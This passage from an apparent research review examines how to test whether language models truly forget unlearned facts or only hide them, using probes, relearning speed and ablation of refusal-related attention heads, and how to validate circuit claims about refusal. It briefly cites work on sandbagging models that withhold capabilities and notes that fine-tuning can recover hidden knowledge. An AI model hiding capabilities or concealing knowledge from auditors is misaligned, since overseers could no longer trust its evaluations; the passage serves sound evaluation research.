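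They traced the drop to a sparse set of attention heads that lowered the probe's score. Ablating about 3% of heads, chosen because they suppress refusal, cut harmful outputs to below 10%, though the abstract could also mean 3% of the suppressing heads. Before any change, two of the models they studied gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in one benchmark.

This supports a necessity claim, that the models needed these heads to give harmful answers as often as they did. It doesn't show that the heads inhibit other components, because Yin and colleagues chose them by each head's direct contribution to the probe's score, which may simply be a negative term in a sum. Part of the drop in harmful answers could also come from garbled answers, which don't count as harmful. Yin and colleagues ablated no more than 3% of heads when they had the models write answers, because ablating more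 could make the output collapse.

Self-repair also limits what ablation can achieve. Other heads may compensate for the ablated ones, as head 11.10 did when McDougall and colleagues ablated head 10.7. If they do so here by suppressing refusal more strongly, the measured effect understates what the ablated heads do, and the 3% would be only part of the suppressing mechanism.

The probe may have learned to recognize harmful requests rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. The high score during the reasoning would then show that the model had detected a harmful request, but not necessarily that it was about to refuse.

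Retraining gives better evidence that the models were already close to refusing. Fine-tuning on 700 examples selected for the size of the drop reduced harmful answers from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in another. The full set of about 40,000 examples did only slightly better. Since so few examples had such a large effect, the models probably already had much of what they needed to refuse.

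### Savings

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same reasoning in 1885 to measure memories he could no longer recall. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and memorized them again. If a list took 20 minutes the first time and 12 minutes the second, the saving was 8 minutes, or 40%. A saving above zero showed that some memory of the list had survived, even when he could not recite it.

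In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut applied the idea to neural networks. They trained a network on a set of associations and then blurred them by training it on others. Rehearsing a few of the original associations brought back the rest.

An example with three weights shows why. Suppose one output is w₁ + w₂, with a target of 2, and another is w₁ + w₃, with a target of −1. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 get both right. If later training pushes w₁ to 0, the outputs become 1 and −2, each too low by 1. Retraining on the first output alone raises w₁ and w₂ by 0.5 each. The second output rises to −1.5, so its error halves even though the retraining didn't include it. In a network that starts with all its weights at zero, the same training moves the second output from 0 to 1, away from its target. The second output improves in the damaged network because the change to w₁ had caused both errors.

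A test of unlearning can therefore retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether it recovers the others. The test needs a comparison with a model that never learned any of these facts, which may score above zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that such a model revealed considerable information about invented authors it had never read about, perhaps because the facts resembled others it had learned.

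### Models that hold, lack or hide the facts

Researchers had used probes and relearning speed to tell removal from concealment without checking them on models where they already knew the answer. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models from GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B. Kaleem invented 156 people, each with a birth city drawn from a list of 12, and taught the models the cities of 108 of them. The unlearning methods then had to make the models forget 48 of these people and remember the other 60. There were three kinds of comparison model:

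- One holds the facts. It learned about all 108 people and never unlearned anything.
- One lacks the facts. It went through the same training without the 48 people.
- One hides the facts. It learned everything and then unlearned the 48 people while its lower layers stayed frozen. Those layers compute exactly what they did before, so they still encode the facts, whatever the model answers.

Kaleem compared unlearned models that met the same three criteria. Each had to get no more than 15% of the forgotten cities right (guessing gives 8%), keep at least 80% of its accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember, and remain nearly as good at predicting ordinary text. Without these criteria, a method could seem to erase more only because it had damaged the model more overall.

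Each test was then scored on how well it distinguished a model from one that never learned the facts. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten person gets a higher value in the first model than in the second, so 0.5 means the test does not separate the two models. For models that hide the facts, the answers scored 0.52 to 0.55 and the answers to rephrased questions scored 0.51 to 0.58, so neither behavioural test could distinguish hidden facts from facts that were never learned.

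The internal tests could. A linear probe that predicted the city from the last layer scored 0.81 to 0.89, and applying the final output step to the middle layers scored 0.88 to 1.00. For the relearning test, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the 48 people and compared the gain on the other half with the gain from retraining on people who were not in the model's earlier training data. This test scored 0.65 to 0.80.

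The tests worked on known cases but gave conflicting results for real unlearning methods. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely than in the original model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal states on the forgotten material towards a random direction.

| Model | Linear probe | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
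| Known to hide the facts | 0.81–0.89 | 0.65–0.80 |
| NPO, GPT-2 small | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61–0.69 |
| NPO, Qwen3 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU, Qwen3 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The facts are gone or nearly gone according to the probe, but not according to the relearning test. The disagreement is clearest for RMU, although that result comes from one run that only just met the matching rule. The disagreement is slight for NPO on Qwen3. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one model that lacked the facts, so nobody knows how much two such models would differ by chance, and 0.58 may be within that range. NPO also met the matching rule on Qwen3 only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on general damage for most of its runs. A third method, gradient difference, never met the rule on either model.

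Kaleem suggests that relearning may be fast because the weights are still close to their old solution, even when a linear probe can no longer detect a signal in the residual stream. The two-weight network from the discussion of learning curves can behave this way. If unlearning sets b to 0 and leaves a at 1, the output is 0, but retraining brings it halfway back to the correct answer in about 0.6 units of time, compared with 4.6 for a network that starts with both weights at 0.01. Whether this head start counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction hardly matters to a developer worried about misuse, because anyone able to fine-tune the model could recover the capability with little training.

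The simplest test needed only the probability of the right answer. A model that never learned about a person should not rank that person's city below other cities. On GPT-2 small, the model that lacked the facts gave the right city an average log probability of −9, while the two NPO models gave it −33 and −36. General damage accounted for more than half of the difference, since NPO also lowered this figure for people whom no model had learned about. The rest was specific to the people whose facts had been unlearned, and every unlearned model showed this specific drop.

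This shows that somebody trained the model to avoid the answer, but not necessarily that the fact is still there. If the right city has become less likely than the other eleven, anyone can recover it by picking the least likely one. If the probabilities of all twelve have fallen together for these people, the output is evidence of unlearning but doesn't reveal which city is right.

A similar reversal can mislead someone who uses a probe. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish passages a model had memorized from paraphrases it had not. One method of suppressing the difference drove probe accuracy well below chance. A probe that is almost always wrong is as informative as one that is almost always right, because its answers can be reversed, so an auditor would be wrong to record this result as successful erasure.

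High probe accuracy can mislead too. Rupa and Andy found that a probe could distinguish two kinds of paraphrase in the middle layers of Mistral-7B with roughly 80% accuracy, even though neither kind was memorized. They also found that NPO and RMU left their probe's signal in place. This does not necessarily contradict Kaleem's result, because their probe only had to detect that a passage was memorized, while Kaleem's had to identify the city.

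Kaleem's models were small, and every fact was a single token. The hidden facts were always in unchanged lower layers, so a test that works on these models could still miss knowledge stored differently.

### What affects relearning speed

Relearning speed depends on the retraining data as well as the unlearned model. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, re-examined a benchmark in which text on a related topic had restored forgotten knowledge best. The benchmark used one pass through each data set, so larger sets got more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best results, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared.

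Yoon and colleagues then had a model unlearn ten invented authors and tested whether it could still name them after retraining. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained questions about the names of different authors, worded like the test. After 50 steps of unlearning with one common method, retraining on the same authors restored no names, while retraining on the same wording restored them after a few updates. Unlearning had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names, so retraining on that phrasing brought the names back too. When the researchers varied the wording before unlearning, the names did not come back after the same 50 steps of unlearning.

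A removal could therefore pass a test that retrains only on related topics, even though a change of wording would undo it. The opposite mistake is to confuse the effect of practice with the sentence form alone with memory. Kaleem's test partly guards against this because the comparison group gets similar practice.

Recovery also depends on which parameters can change. Yoon and colleagues found that a model recovered forgotten answers faster when they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) than when they trained all the weights. In the two-weight network with a at 1 and b at 0, the output recovers if b can change but never if only a can.

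The same choice matters during unlearning. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature. When the compressing weights stayed fixed during this second stage, restoring one constant in the output layer raised the network's score for detecting the feature from 0.51 to 0.82 (on the same kind of scale as Kaleem's scores). When those weights could change, the same repair left the score at 0.50, and a linear probe reached only 0.51. A more flexible probe still scored 0.72, so some information about the feature remained even though the output no longer showed it and the linear probe could not detect it.

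One attempted repair made the output larger but responded more strongly when the feature was absent. A recovery test therefore needs to include inputs without the feature, or a general rise in output will look like a memory.

Two unlearning methods are also hard to compare if their models have forgotten different amounts before retraining, because a model that still answers half the questions has less to regain than one that answers none. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes this problem and therefore compares versions with nearly equal accuracy before retraining.

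*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) treats a rise in performance after random noise is added to a model's weights as a sign that the model had been withholding a capability.

### "This circuit produces refusal"

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call on researchers to validate measures of a model's internal mechanisms before treating them as safety metrics. An invented example shows what this would involve for a claim about refusal.

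Suppose researchers pick out 20 attention heads, ten that detect harm and ten that write refusals, and claim that "this circuit produces refusal". The log-odds of refusing are 4 on a harmful request and −5 on a harmless one, a difference of 9 that the claim has to explain. To ablate a head, the researchers replace its output with its output on the harmless request. Ablating all 20 heads on the harmful request lowers the log-odds from 4 to −2, and the probability of refusing from 98% to 12%.

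The researchers next move the 20 heads only halfway towards their harmless outputs, and the probability of refusing is then 56%. Measured in probability, the decline from 98% to 12% is almost a straight line, as if each head added its own share. The log-odds fall from 4 to 0.25 to −2, so more of the loss comes in the first half, as it would if the components depended on one another.

Researchers who base safety claims on ablation also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In one experiment in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), an ablation cut formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but in 15% of cases the model deflected the request instead. A label that covered only formal refusals would have classed these deflections as failures.

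As matched controls, the researchers ablate other sets of 20 heads from the same layers, with outputs of similar size. This lowers the log-odds by less than 1 point, compared with 6 for the circuit. They also test the model on ordinary questions with the circuit ablated, because it may need the circuit's heads for everything it does.

The log-odds are 4 with both groups of heads intact, 0 with only the detection heads ablated, −1 with only the refusal heads ablated, and −2 with both ablated. The interaction is 4 − 0 + 1 − 2 = +3, so each group has a larger effect when the other is intact. A floor can't explain this interaction, because ablating both groups lowers the log-odds further than ablating either alone. Like Chu and colleagues, the researchers test which group comes first by ablating the detection heads, and they find that the refusal heads' output falls.

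The isolation test keeps the 20 heads at their normal outputs and replaces the rest of the model's outputs with those from the harmless request. The log-odds reach 2, so the circuit supplies 7 of the 9 points, and something else supplies the remainder.

**Allowance for repair.** Ablation lowered performance by 6 points, but isolation recovered 7. The researchers find a few heads that contribute more after the ablation, together adding 1 point. When they hold those heads at their normal outputs, the ablation lowers performance by 7 points. A monitor would have to watch these heads too.

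Finally, they calibrate the whole procedure by running it on small networks that they built themselves. Some have one route to refusal, and others have two, either of which is enough. In four out of ten two-route networks, the search finds one route and misses the other, so it could also have missed a route in the real model.

The researchers can now say that, on these requests, the 20 heads account for 7 of the 9 points by which harm raises the log-odds of refusing, that the refusal heads depend partly on the detection heads, and that their search may have missed another route. This is narrower than "this circuit produces refusal", and leaving out any one test would weaken it further:

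| Missing test | Wording that is left |
|---|---|
| Continuous measure | "Ablating these heads makes refusals rarer", with nothing on how the loss builds up |
| Matched controls | "The model refuses less after losing 20 heads", which may be true of any 20 |
| Joint ablation | "Refusal depends on something in this set", with nothing on how the two groups are related |
| Isolation | "The model needs these heads to refuse as often as it does", but not "they produce refusal" |
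| Allowance for repair | "Refusal falls by 6 points once other heads have responded", which understates the circuit's share |
| Calibration | "Our search picked out these heads", with an unknown chance that it missed another route |
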